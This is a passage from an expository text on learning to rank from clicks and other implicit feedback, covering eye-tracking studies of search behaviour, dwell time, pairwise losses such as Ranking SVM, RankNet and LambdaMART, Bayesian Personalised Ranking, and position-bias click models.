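In the first phase, 34 Cornell undergraduates used Google to answer ten questions, and the eye-tracker gave usable data for 29 of the students. For five questions, they had to find a particular page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan, the statistician. For the other five, they had to find a fact, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. The students chose their own queries. A server between them and Google removed the advertisements and saved every page of results.

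The second phase had 22 new students, 16 of whom gave usable eye-tracking data. Six of the 16 saw Google's normal results, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole list in reverse order. When asked afterwards, none had suspected that anyone had altered the results.

On average, the students read from the top. Before clicking on the third result, they had looked at the second 83% of the time and the first 74%, but the fourth only 48%. These figures are probably a little low, since the tracker sometimes failed to register a look even at the link a student then clicked. The assumption behind the rule is right most of the time, though some "skipped" links were never read.

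The eye-tracking also showed position bias. Only the first five or six results usually fitted on the screen, and students looked at the rest much less often. When they clicked on the top result, they had already looked at the sixth in only 4% of cases. An excellent page in eighth place will therefore get few clicks, because few people will see it.

Differences in visibility cannot explain what happened at the very top of the list. Students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more. Google might simply have put the better page first, so the researchers asked separate judges which of the two abstracts looked more promising. An abstract here means the title, extract and address shown for a result. This table counts the searches in which a student clicked on only one of the top two results:

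| Order shown | Abstract the judges preferred | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

Across both groups, the better abstract got 34 of 36 clicks when it came first, but only 9 of 24 when it came second. If students had chosen by the abstracts alone, the two proportions would have been about the same.

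The 2005 paper attributes the difference to trust in Google, which is why researchers call it trust bias. The 2007 article concludes that position affects clicking, but only suggests trust as a possible reason. Impatience could produce much the same pattern. When students clicked on the top result, they had looked at the second one beforehand in only 57% of cases, so many of them may have taken the first link that seemed good enough. The counts are also small and come from a handful of students. Whether the cause is trust or impatience, a click on the top result is weaker evidence of quality than a click further down.

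The reversed lists also revealed what Joachims and colleagues call quality-of-context bias, in which people settle for worse results when the list is poor. Students who got reversed lists looked further down the page, and their clicks had an average position of 4.03, compared with 2.66 in the normal lists. But this did not completely make up for the poor ranking. When judges ranked the abstracts on each page, with 1 as the best, the ones students clicked had an average rank of 2.10 in the normal lists and 2.45 in the reversed lists. A click is therefore weaker evidence of a result's quality when it comes from a poor list.

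"Optimizing Search Engines Using Clickthrough Data" (2002) forms a preference pair only when a user clicks a result after passing over a higher one, and it compares only results from the same list. This requires no estimate of how likely the user was to see each result. Later methods correct for position by estimating that probability, called the item's propensity.

### How often clicks agree with judges

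To find out how reliable these pairs are, the researchers compared them with rankings by human judges, who saw the results in random order and could give ties. In the first phase, the judges ranked only abstracts. In the second, they ranked the abstracts and, separately, the full pages. The table shows how often pairs drawn from clicks agreed with a judge who had a definite preference; random guessing would agree 50% of the time.

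| Source of the pairs | Abstracts, phase one | Abstracts, phase two | Full pages, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another judge | 89.5% | 82.5% | 86.4% |
| Clicked result beats unclicked results above it | 80.8% | 83.1% | 78.2% |
| The same, using only the last click | 83.1% | 83.8% | 80.9% |
| Later click beats earlier click | 67.2% | 46.9% | 64.3% |
| Clicked result beats the unclicked one just below | 84.1% | 70.4% | 67.4% |

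In the second phase, the basic rule's pairs agreed with judges of the abstracts about as often as the judges agreed with one another. The rule's accuracy did not change significantly when the researchers swapped or reversed the results, which supports the idea that comparisons within a list largely avoid the biases that distort click counts.

Its agreement with judges who had read the full pages was lower, at 78.2%, while the judges agreed with each other 86.4% of the time. Some drop was to be expected, because the students had chosen from the abstracts.

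The last two rules show that a plausible interpretation of clicks can easily be wrong. In the second phase, judges comparing abstracts agreed less than half the time that a result clicked later was better than one clicked earlier, although someone who comes back and clicks again might be expected to have found something better. Agreement was higher when judges saw the full pages, perhaps because misleading abstracts had led people to click on the earlier results.

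The rule in the last row has the highest accuracy in the first phase, but this overstates how well it detects preferences, because Google had usually put the better result higher. A student who always clicked on the top link without reading anything would have scored 62.4%. When the results were reversed, the rule was 70% accurate, still better than chance. Even when these pairs are correct, they only confirm the existing order, so they don't show a ranker what to change.

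The basic rule produced an average of 1.37 pairs per query. At that rate, an engine with a million queries a day would collect well over a million pairs daily, far more than any team of assessors could supply. But the students were young and experienced with search engines, and they had no reason to cheat. Website owners do have a reason to click on their own results, and Joachims and colleagues did not test how well the rule would work if they did so.

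### Pairs from reformulated searches

The rule can only compare results that appeared in the same list, and it needs at least one click. About 40% of the queries in the second phase got no clicks. *Query Chains* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2005) introduced a way to use many of these failed searches.

A query chain is a series of searches in which someone rewords a query until she finds what she wants. For example, a visitor searched the Cornell University library's website for "NDLF", wanting the site of the National Digital Library Foundation. She got only meeting minutes that mentioned it, probably because the page she wanted did not contain the abbreviation. Suppose she then searches for the full name and clicks on the right page. She would presumably have preferred to see that page the first time, so the engine can record that, for the query "NDLF", this page should rank above the results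 she ignored. Chains can also correct spelling. Library users often searched for "Lexis Nexus" before finding the database they wanted, Lexis Nexis.

The most reliable preference pairs came from searches without any clicks. People usually look at the top two results, so if someone clicks on neither and rewords the query, the page they click on later is probably better than both. Judges who had read the pages agreed with these pairs 84.5% of the time, close to the 86.4% agreement between judges. If the earlier search had received a click, pairs that compared the later page with skipped results were right only 68.0% of the time. Someone who clicks may have found part of what they needed, while leaving without a click is a fairly clear rejection of the top results. Joachims and colleagues suggest that memory also matters, because the earlier results are no longer on the screen when the person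 chooses again.

An engine also has to work out which searches belong together. Radlinski and Joachims sorted 1,285 library queries into chains by hand and trained a classifier to do the same, using signs such as shared words and overlapping results. The classifier was right 94.3% of the time. Assuming that any two queries from the same internet address within half an hour belonged together was right 91.6% of the time, so they used that simpler rule instead.

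Radlinski and Joachims extracted 120,134 preference pairs from 9,949 queries and 7,429 clicks. Only 45,610 of the pairs did not rely on chains. They trained a ranker on the pairs with a Ranking SVM, a method that learns from preference pairs. In nearly every pair, the preferred result had been ranked below the other, so a ranker could satisfy most of them by reversing every list. To prevent this, they made the ranker favor the original order unless there was enough evidence to change it.

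They then tested the ranker on the library's visitors by mixing its results with another ranker's and counting the clicks on each. Visitors favoured the new ranker on 32% of queries and the original on 20%, with no difference on the rest. The margin over a ranker trained without chains was smaller, 17% to 13%. Both differences were statistically significant, although the collection had only about 13,500 pages and many visitors searched with the same few words.

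### Reading time

The rules so far use only what people do on the results page. What people do after clicking can help correct that evidence. If a headline exaggerates what is in the article, many people will click but few will stay. *Beyond Clicks*, a 2014 paper by Xing Yi and colleagues at Yahoo, made this case for news recommenders and proposed the time a reader spends on an item as a better sign of interest than the click alone.

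Search companies have long used dwell time, the time a user spends on a page after clicking, as a crude sign of satisfaction. *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Awadallah and colleagues, 2014) describes a popular rule that counts only clicks followed by at least 30 seconds on the page. The rule removes many accidental clicks and clicks on misleading titles, but it assumes that satisfied readers need the same amount of time on every page.

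Time spent on a page is an imperfect sign of satisfaction. Someone who wants to know when the next bus leaves can find the answer in five seconds and leave satisfied, while another reader may spend four minutes on a badly written page trying to find out whether it contains what she needs. A long page also takes longer to read than an equally good short one, and a difficult page takes longer than an easy one. Kim and colleagues estimated separate distributions of dwell time for satisfied and dissatisfied clicks on different kinds of page, and used these to predict satisfaction significantly better than earlier models. Yi and colleagues made a similar adjustment by comparing times within the same device and type of content.

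Kelly and Belkin's *Display Time as Implicit Feedback* (2004) is the strongest challenge to reading time as a sign of preference. Kelly and Belkin gave seven doctoral students laptops that recorded everything they did on them for fourteen weeks. Each week the students looked again at pages they had visited, said which task each belonged to, and rated its usefulness from 1 to 7. Across 4,845 ratings, Kelly and Belkin found no general relationship between how long a student had displayed a page and how useful the student rated it. Display times differed significantly between tasks and between students.

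Seven people are too few to settle the question, and Kelly and Belkin did not claim that their results would apply to others. The students also gave fairly high ratings, with averages between 4.6 and 6.1, so there may have been too few useless pages to reveal a difference. But the study covered people's real tasks over a whole semester, whereas many of the studies that found a link had looked at a single activity, such as reading news, where someone who likes an article tends to read to the end.

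In Kelly and Belkin's experiment, software on the laptops kept failing, so they tried to fill the gaps with times calculated from a server that handled the students' web traffic. For the 2,776 page views with both measurements, the two were almost uncorrelated (0.013), and they discarded the server's times. A server records when someone requests the next page but not whether they have switched to another window or left the room, so "time on page" can mean different things in different logs.

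White and Kelly (2006), in *A Study on the Effects of Personalization and Task Information*, used logs from a long-running study of people's ordinary searches to test whether adjusting the reading-time threshold by task and by person helps. Setting a different threshold for each task improved the results, but setting one for each person made them worse. A likely reason is that the same person sometimes looks up a train and sometimes reads a research paper, so their average reading time is a poor guide to either.

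Reading time is more useful in combination with other behaviour. *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* (Fox, Karnawat and colleagues, 2005) reports a study of people searching at work. A modified browser recorded their behaviour and prompted them to rate their satisfaction with individual pages and whole searches. The best predictions of satisfaction with a page combined clicks, reading time and how the person left the page. Returning to the results after a minute means something different from printing the page after a minute.

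Watch time, like reading time, depends on length as well as preference. If one viewer watches 12 minutes of an hour-long lecture and another watches all of a three-minute song, the lecture has four times the watch time, even though its viewer left after a fifth of it. Ranking by minutes favours long videos, while ranking by the proportion watched favours short ones. YouTube chose to predict watch time partly because ranking by clicks promoted videos with misleading titles, and it then had to deal with the problem of length.

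### Separating preference from confidence

Clicks and viewing records also contain almost no negative evidence, a limitation that matters most for recommenders. A viewer who has never watched a programme may dislike it, may never have heard of it, or may have been out when it was on. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) dealt with this problem while building a television recommender.

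"Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets" points out that viewing counts, unlike star ratings, do not show how strong a preference is. A viewer may love a film and see it once, yet watch a series she only quite likes every week. Repeated viewing does make it less likely that she watched by accident.

Hu and colleagues therefore split each record into two numbers. If r is the number of times a viewer has watched a programme in full, then:

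- her preference, p, is 1 if r is greater than 0, and 0 if she has never watched it
- the confidence in that preference, c, is 1 + αr

The constant α determines how quickly confidence grows. Hu and colleagues got good results with α set to 40.

As in matrix factorisation for ratings, every viewer and every programme gets a vector, and the dot product of the two is the predicted preference. The system looks for the vectors that minimise the following sum over all pairs of viewer and programme:

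c × (p − predicted preference)², plus λ × (the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the vectors)

Suppose the system predicts a preference of 0.5 for three programmes, and the viewer has never watched the first, has watched 70% of the second, and has watched the third twice:

| Viewing record | r | Preference, p | Confidence, c | Cost of predicting 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never watched | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
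| Watched 70% | 0.7 | 1 | 29 | 7.25 |
| Watched twice | 2 | 1 | 81 | 20.25 |

The same error counts 81 times as much for the programme the viewer watched twice as for the one she never watched. Because not watching a programme is such weak evidence against it, the system can easily recommend an unwatched one that similar viewers liked.

The sum can easily have several billion terms, but alternating least squares keeps the calculation manageable because nearly all of them have a confidence of exactly 1. The system calculates the part that covers all programmes at a confidence of 1 and reuses it for every viewer, then adds a correction for the few programmes each viewer has watched. The work grows in proportion to the number of recorded viewings, and about ten rounds are usually enough.

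In practice, preference and confidence are not fully separate. High confidence pushes the predicted preference closer to 1, so the system still tends to give higher scores to programmes like those people watch habitually. If a viewer leaves the same channel on every night, the system could assign very high confidence to a programme she barely notices. Hu and colleagues also got good results with a logarithmic formula, in which the hundredth viewing adds much less confidence than the second.

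Abandoned films are harder to handle. If a viewer turns off a film in disgust after a tenth of it, r is 0.1, so the basic formula treats the film as one she likes, with five times the confidence it gives an unseen film. Designers can require a minimum amount of viewing before p becomes 1, as Hu and colleagues suggest. The film then has a preference of 0 but keeps its confidence of 5, so it counts as stronger evidence of dislike than a film she never started. But the confidence still rises with every minute she watches. If the minimum were half the film, giving up after 40% of it would produce a confidence of 17 and count as stronger evidence of dislike than giving up after a tenth.

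## Training a ranking model on preference pairs

Clicks and assessors' side-by-side choices both yield preference pairs. Each pair covers only two items, but a search engine also has to rank pages nobody has compared, for queries nobody has typed before. Designers therefore describe each item by its features, such as the share of the query's words that appear in its title, and train a model to find which features preferred items tend to have.

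### Comparing items or scoring them

Cohen, Schapire and Singer (1999), in *Learning to Order Things*, divided ranking into two steps. Their system first learns a function that takes two items and returns a number between 0 and 1, where a value near 1 means that the first item should go above the second. It then looks for the order that agrees best with these comparisons. In their example, someone looks at a list of unread email and opens the third message first. Her choice suggests that the message belonged above the others, though it doesn't prove that the message was urgent. Using pairs also avoids assuming that a rating of 7 means the same thing to everyone.

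The comparison function was a weighted vote among "ranking experts", which could be search engines. The experts start with equal weight. After each round of feedback, the system calculates the share of the user's pairs that each expert got wrong, and multiplies that expert's weight by β raised to the power of that share, where β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, an expert that got every pair wrong loses half its weight, one that got half of them wrong keeps 71%, and one that made no mistakes keeps it all. The system then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Cohen and colleagues proved that over many rounds the combined function cannot do much worse than the best single expert.

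Turning the comparisons into a list is harder, because majority preferences can form a cycle. If three engines return the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No list satisfies all three majorities. Cohen and colleagues showed that finding the best compromise is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case quickly. They offered a fast method that always achieves at least half of the best possible agreement with the preferences. That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because every preference agrees with either a given order or its reverse, so the better of the two also achieves at least half.

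Most later rankers give each item a single score and sort by it. This prevents cycles, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Ranking a thousand pages also takes only a thousand scores, instead of 499,500 pairwise comparisons. The preference pairs are needed only for training.

RankBoost, which Yoav Freund and his colleagues described in 2003, builds a ranking score from many crude rules, each of which might test a single feature against a threshold. In each round, it picks a rule that puts many of the training pairs in the right order and gives that rule a weight. It then increases the importance of the pairs still in the wrong order, so that they count more in the choice of the next rule. An item's score is the weighted sum of all the rules' outputs.

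### Ranking SVM

Ranking SVM, which Joachims proposed in 2002 for learning from clicks, also gives each page a score. It is designed to maximize Kendall's tau, the measure of agreement that Voorhees used to compare orderings of search systems. Five pages form ten pairs. If the ranker's order and the user's ideal order agree on seven pairs and disagree on three, tau is (7 − 3) ÷ 10, or 0.4. Raising tau therefore means reducing the number of pairs in the wrong order. Clicks reveal the user's preferred order for only some pairs, so Ranking SVM counts errors among those.

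The score is a weighted sum of a page's features, and training consists of choosing the weights. Minimising the number of wrong pairs directly is again too hard for large problems. Joachims borrowed a substitute from the support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for separating two classes of data. For every pair in which page A should rank above page B, Ranking SVM asks for

score of A ≥ score of B + 1 − ξ

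where ξ, the slack, is zero or more and measures how far A falls short of a lead of 1. Training finds the feature weights that minimise

½ × (sum of the squared weights) + C × (sum of the slacks)

Without the required lead, a ranker could satisfy every constraint by setting all its weights to zero, since every page would then tie. The squared weights are there because a ranker could otherwise reach the required lead by multiplying all its weights by a large number. Designers choose C, and a high value makes the ranker fit the training pairs closely, including the mistaken ones.

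Suppose a ranker uses two features: the share of the query's words that appear in the page's title, with a weight of 2, and whether Google lists the page in its top ten (1 if it does, 0 if not), with a weight of 0.5. Page A has the values 0.6 and 0, so it scores 1.2. Page B has 0.1 and 1, so it scores 0.7. If a user preferred A, the order is right, but A leads by only 0.5. The required margin is 1, so the slack is 0.5.

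Subtracting B's features from A's gives 0.5 and −1. Applying the weights to these differences gives A's lead, 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The ranker puts A first whenever this result is positive. Learning to rank pairs therefore becomes a matter of classifying difference vectors as positive or negative, and Joachims could adapt existing SVM software to do it. The subtraction also cancels everything the two pages have in common, including any feature that describes only the query, since both pages in a pair are results for the same query.

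Joachims tested the method on Striver, a search engine he built. Striver sent each query to five other search engines, combined the links they returned and ranked the combined list. Its features included each link's position in the five engines' results, the similarity between the query and the page's title, and about 20,000 attributes of the page's address, such as its domain and country.

In October 2001, Thorsten Joachims used his metasearch engine, Striver, for all his own searches and collected 112 queries with at least one click. For each clicked link, he also added 50 artificial pairs that placed it above random links from the candidate pool, which kept the learned ranking fairly close to the original rankings. With enough training queries, Ranking SVM got only about 10% of held-out pairs wrong, and Google and MSNSearch did substantially worse. However, the comparison was biased against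 those two, because pairs inferred from clicks always contradict the displayed order, which Striver had assembled from Google's and MSNSearch's results.

The live test was fairer. About 20 researchers and students in an artificial intelligence group at the University of Dortmund used Striver from the end of October, and by 20 November they had supplied 260 training queries. From then until 2 December, Striver mixed the learned ranking with one of three others and recorded which ranking's links got more clicks. One of the three, Toprank, listed every engine's first result, then every engine's second, and so on.

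| Learned ranking compared with | Queries with more clicks on the learned ranking | Queries with more clicks on the other | Equal clicks | No clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 29 | 13 | 27 | 19 |
| MSNSearch | 18 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Toprank | 21 | 9 | 11 | 11 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The learned ranker had an advantage over Google because its inputs included Google's position for each link and it served only one small group of users. It learned, for instance, to favour CiteSeer, a library of computer science papers. Toprank is the better comparison because it drew on the same five engines, and users preferred the learned ranking to Toprank's as well.

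### RankNet and the Bradley–Terry model

Ranking SVM gives a lead but no probability. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, introduced RankNet, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that A should rank above B:

P(A above B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The logistic function converts the difference between the scores of items A and B into the probability that a person prefers A. This probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. If the person did prefer A, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability.

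The same two pages, A and B, have scores of 1.2 and 0.7. The difference is 0.5, so the probability is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.61) = 0.62 and the loss is −ln(0.62) = 0.47. The gradient that raises A's score and lowers B's has a size of one minus the probability, here 0.38. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.38, the loss 0.97 and the gradient 0.62. RankNet therefore makes its largest corrections when it scores the less preferred page far above the preferred one.

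Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model with the same form in 1952, for experiments in which judges compare items in pairs. The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a positive strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of their strengths. A chess player with strength 3 has a 75% chance of beating one with strength 1. If an item's strength is e raised to the power of its score, our two pages have strengths of 3.32 and 2.01, and the probability that the stronger page wins is 3.32 ÷ (3.32 + 2.01), which is again 0.62.

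Burges and colleagues mentioned this connection but called the assumption of underlying strengths too restrictive, because no set of strengths can make A certain to beat B and B certain to beat C. The logistic function has the same limitation, since a probability of exactly 1 would require an infinite difference in scores. For finite scores, the two models are identical.

The model also implies that the probabilities for two pairs determine the probability for a third. If A beats B with probability 0.6, and B beats C with probability 0.6, the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), so A must beat C with probability 0.69. Real judges' preferences may not follow this rule. RankNet can still train on contradictory pairs, but the scores it learns will be a compromise between them.

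Ranking SVM, RankNet and RankBoost use different pairwise losses, which penalize the ranker for scoring the less preferred item too high relative to the preferred one. The table compares these penalties for various leads, where the lead is the preferred item's score minus the other item's score. A negative lead means that the ranker has the pair in the wrong order.

| Lead of the preferred item | Ranking SVM | RankNet | RankBoost |
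|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| −3 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 20.09 |

The bottom row matters most for click data, because some of the pairs inferred from clicks are wrong. If a user accidentally clicks on a page that should score three points lower than the other page in the pair, RankBoost's penalty is more than 30 times its penalty for a correctly ordered pair with a lead of 0.5. Under the other two losses, the penalty for large errors grows only linearly. Burges and colleagues expected this to make RankNet more robust to noisy labels than a squared penalty would.

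These losses stay the same if every page's score for a query rises by 100 points, so the scores, like the comparisons used for training, do not show whether any of the pages is useful.

RankNet was a small neural network trained on data from a commercial search engine. The data covered 17,004 queries, each with up to 1,000 pages described by 569 features. On the test queries, RankNet reached an NDCG of 0.488 over the first 15 places, against 0.460 for the best of four other methods. A version without a hidden layer scored 0.477, so most of the improvement came from the pairwise loss rather than the hidden layer. The scores look low partly because assessors graded only about 1% of the test pages, and the calculation treated the rest as irrelevant.

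### Giving more weight to the top of the list

Someone searching the web seldom looks past the first few results, but RankNet treats an error at place 90 as seriously as one at place 2. An example adapted from Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, shows the trouble this causes. A list contains two relevant pages and many irrelevant ones:

| Places of the two relevant pages | Pairs in the wrong order | NDCG |
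|---|---|---|
| 1 and 15 | 13 | 0.77 |
| 4 and 10 | 11 | 0.44 |

The second list has fewer pairs in the wrong order, because one relevant page has climbed five places while the other has dropped only three. But it is much worse for the user, who now has to get past three irrelevant pages before she reaches a relevant one.

Training directly on NDCG would avoid this problem, but gradient descent needs a useful gradient, which NDCG doesn't provide. A small change in scores usually leaves the order of the pages, and therefore NDCG, unchanged. When two pages do swap places, NDCG changes abruptly.

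LambdaRank avoids the problem by sorting the pages by their current scores before it calculates any corrections. For each pair with different grades, it multiplies RankNet's force by the amount NDCG would change if the two pages swapped places. It then adds up the forces on each page, which point upward for pairs where the page should rank higher and downward for pairs where it should rank lower. Burges calls these totals lambdas and compares them to little arrows attached to the pages.

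Suppose relevant pages sit at places 2 and 12, each just below an irrelevant one. Swapping places 1 and 2 would change NDCG about 42 times as much as swapping places 11 and 12. If the score differences are the same, LambdaRank applies a gradient about 42 times as large to the top pair. LambdaRank needs a grade for each page, or at least a record of whether users clicked on it, to calculate these changes, so preference pairs alone are not enough.

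Burges and his colleagues found the rule by experiment rather than deriving it from NDCG. To check that it led to high NDCG, they nudged the weights of trained models in random directions and looked for any improvement. If 459 random nudges all make the ranking worse, one can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of possible nudges would make it better. The trained models passed this test, which suggests they had reached at least a local maximum.

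LambdaMART uses the same forces to train decision trees instead of a neural network. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a page, such as whether its title contains more than half of the query's words, and outputs a number. LambdaMART adds trees one at a time, training each to predict the forces that remain after the earlier trees. A page's score is the sum of all the trees' numbers.

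### The Yahoo! challenge

In 2010 Yahoo! ran a public contest on data from its own search engine. Chapelle and Chang (2011), in *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview*, report that 1,055 teams registered. The main track had 19,944 training queries, and professional editors graded the pages on five levels. Yahoo! withheld the queries and page addresses and released only 519 numerical features for each page. These features covered clicks, skips, reading times and matches between query and text, so users' behaviour informed the rankers even though editors supplied the grades.

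Yahoo! scored the entries by expected reciprocal rank (ERR), which models a user who reads down the list until a page satisfies her. The ranking scores 1 if she stops at the first result, ½ if she stops at the second, and so on. ERR is the expected value of this score.

| Ranker | ERR |
|---|---|
| A single text-matching feature | 0.4285 |
| Linear Ranking SVM | 0.4368 |
| Boosted trees that predict each page's grade separately | 0.4620 |
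| Second place | 0.4679 |
| Winner | 0.4686 |

A team from Microsoft Research won, although its lead over second place was not statistically significant. *Learning to Rank Using an Ensemble of Lambda-Gradient Models* (Burges, Svore and colleagues, 2011) describes the team's entry, which averaged the scores of 12 models, including eight LambdaMART models and two LambdaRank neural networks. The team tried more sophisticated ways of combining the models, but simple averaging worked just as well.

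Chapelle and Chang were surprised to find that changing from a linear model to boosted trees raised ERR by 0.025, while everything the winners added to ordinary boosted trees raised it by only another 0.007. A linear model inevitably makes many errors, so it matters a great deal which ones its loss penalises most. A large set of trees can fit the grades closely enough that predicting each page's grade separately also produces a good order.

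The loss still made some difference. In the winning team's trials on part of the training data, single LambdaMART models had an ERR between 0.460 and 0.464, compared with 0.455 for boosted trees trained without the weighted pairs and 0.453 for the LambdaRank networks. Chapelle and Chang calculated that choosing the best of the top ten entries separately for each query would have given an ERR of 0.497. No real system could choose this way, but the result shows that the leading rankers made different mistakes.

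### Trees and neural networks since then

LambdaMART remained the leading method for about a decade. *Are Neural Rankers Still Outperformed by Gradient Boosted Decision Trees?* (Qin, Yan and colleagues, 2021) found that the many reports of neural rankers surpassing it relied on comparisons with a weak implementation. Recent neural rankers performed worse than the version in LightGBM, Microsoft's free software for decision trees, sometimes by as much as 15%.

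One cause was the scale of the features. A count of clicks can run from zero to millions, which makes a neural network hard to train, whereas a tree only splits on whether the count is above some threshold. Qin and colleagues replaced the raw values with logarithms, used larger networks, and added random noise to the training data to keep the networks from memorising it. They also had the network process all the pages for a query together. An average of several such networks roughly matched LambdaMART or beat it.

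*DenoiseRank* (Wang, Nakov and Liang, 2026) instead uses a network that starts from random grades and removes the noise step by step to predict a grade for each page. The table gives NDCG over the first ten places, multiplied by 100, on three public collections of web search data.

| Collection | LambdaMART (LightGBM) | Neural ensemble, 2021 | DenoiseRank, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Web30K | 51.5 | 53.7 | 54.6 |
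| Yahoo! | 78.0 | 78.0 | 78.4 |
| Istella | 76.1 | 76.4 | 75.8 |

The networks are clearly ahead only on Web30K. When only the top result is scored, LambdaMART beats DenoiseRank by 71.9 to 71.4 on the Yahoo! data and by 75.0 to 70.0 on Istella.

Qin and colleagues' experiments also count against pairwise losses for neural networks. On Web30K, a plain network trained on pairs with RankNet's loss had an NDCG of 46.7 over the first five places, and LambdaRank's weighting did not improve it (46.6). The same kind of network scored 48.2 with a softmax loss, which compares all the pages for a query at once. For a list of two pages, one of them relevant, the softmax loss is the same as RankNet's, so it extends the same idea to whole lists. Qin and colleagues cite earlier work in which trees, by contrast, did better with LambdaMART's weighted pairs than with softmax.

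Results on public datasets graded by editors may not carry over to a shop whose models learn from clicks and orders. In *Industry Insights from Comparing Deep Learning and GBDT Models*, Lutz, Wilm and Duwe (2025) compare neural networks with gradient-boosted trees on the search engine of OTTO, a German online retailer. They trained several neural networks on 43 million records of customer behaviour and chose a simple one for a live test because the more complex ones had predicted orders less well. Over eight weeks, it produced small gains over OTTO's existing LambdaMART ranker, with 1.86% more clicks and 0.56% more revenue, while the number of items sold stayed level.

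The kind of data explains much of the difference between these results. The public collections consist of numerical features, which suit trees. OTTO's network could also learn from product descriptions and categories, which trees handle poorly. Neural networks have a large advantage when a ranker has to read the text of a page, but LambdaMART is still a strong choice when each page is represented by a few hundred numbers.

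### Chosen and unchosen items

A recommender often has only a record of what each person bought or watched, without grades or a list of results showing which links were skipped. *BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2009) introduced Bayesian Personalised Ranking, which adapts pairwise training to such data. The method pairs every item a user has chosen with every item they have not, and assumes that the user prefers the chosen one. It forms no pairs from two chosen items or two unchosen ones.

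The rest resembles RankNet, except that each user has her own item scores, which can come from matrix factorisation, for example. The probability that she prefers item i to item j is the logistic function of i's score minus j's. The loss is again the negative logarithm of this probability, plus a penalty on large numbers in the vectors. The word "Bayesian" refers to this penalty, which follows from assuming in advance that the numbers are probably close to zero.

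Rendle and colleagues objected to the usual alternative, which trains a model to predict 1 for chosen items and 0 for all others. The items labelled 0 are the ones the system will later have to rank. A model flexible enough to fit its training data perfectly would score them all 0 and could not order them. Such models work only because regularisation prevents a perfect fit. The television recommender of Hu and colleagues also depends on regularisation in this way, although its low confidence in unwatched programmes makes the problem less severe.

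Pairing each product a customer bought with every product they didn't buy produces an enormous training set. A customer with ten purchases at a shop with a million products accounts for almost ten million pairs. Bayesian Personalised Ranking therefore draws pairs at random and adjusts the model slightly after each one. Going through the data user by user would converge much more slowly, because it would adjust the model many times in a row for the same purchase, each time against a different unchosen product. Random draws usually produce a good model long before the system has used every pair.

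In Rendle and colleagues' experiments, the same kinds of model ranked items better when trained this way than with their usual methods. The personal rankings also scored higher than any single ranking shared by all users could have. However, the method counts all pairs equally, so like RankNet it gives no extra weight to the top of the list.

Its more serious flaw is that it does not distinguish items a person rejected from items she never saw. Suppose a customer buys a tent. She has looked at an umbrella several times and decided against it, and she has never come across the shop's best camping stove. The method creates one pair in which the tent beats the umbrella and another in which the tent beats the stove, and treats both pairs as equally good evidence of her preferences. Rendle and colleagues acknowledged that unchosen items include both things people do not want and things they may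 want later, but their pairs do not separate the two. Later work kept the same definition of a negative item. *Debiased Explainable Pairwise Ranking from Implicit Feedback* (2021), for example, still describes negative items as those the user has not interacted with.

The stove's score for her can recover if enough similar customers have bought it, because their purchases raise that score too. A product that the shop has hardly shown to anyone lacks those purchases. It appears in many pairs, almost always as the loser, so training lowers its score simply because few customers have seen it. Joachims's rule for clicks is stricter, because it counts a link as rejected only if the user had probably seen it.

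Developers of language models use the same logistic loss as RankNet to train reward models, which score a language model's answers so that further training can favour the better ones. An annotator chooses between two answers to the same prompt, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the logistic function of the difference between the chosen answer's score and the other's. Unlike a shop's purchase records, these data come from someone who was shown both options. The annotator may judge badly or in haste, but she had the chance to read the answer she rejected.

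## Correcting clicks for position and exposure

A ranker trained on clicks learns from users' responses to an earlier ranker's results. If the earlier ranker put a good page in eighth place, few people clicked on it, and a new ranker trained on the uncorrected clicks will leave it near eighth place. Joachims's 2002 rule partly avoids this by comparing a clicked result only with those the user probably skipped, but in every pair it produces, the preferred result was displayed below the other. Later methods estimate each item's propensity, here the probability that the user saw it, and use that estimate to correct the clicks.

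### Models of how people click

The simplest click model is the examination model, also known as the position-based model. It assumes that a user clicks on a result if she looks at it and finds it relevant, and that her chance of looking depends only on its position:

chance of a click = chance that she looks at that position × chance that she finds the page relevant

Suppose a search engine shows two pages 100 times each for the same query:

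| Page | Position | Clicks per 100 showings | Share of users who look | Estimated relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30 | 100% | 0.30 ÷ 1.00 = 0.3 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 20% | 0.10 ÷ 0.20 = 0.5 |

Page A gets three times as many clicks as page B, but page B appeals to a larger share of the people who see it. Relevance in this model means only that the title and extract looked worth clicking.

The examination model does not account for the effect of the other results on the page. In the cascade model, a user reads from the top, clicks on the first result she finds relevant, and leaves. Suppose she has a probability of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 of finding the first, second and third results relevant. She then reaches the third with a probability of (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3 and clicks on it with a probability of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. If the first result is replaced by one with a probability of 0.9,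 the probability of a click on the third falls to 0.036, even though the third result and its position are the same.

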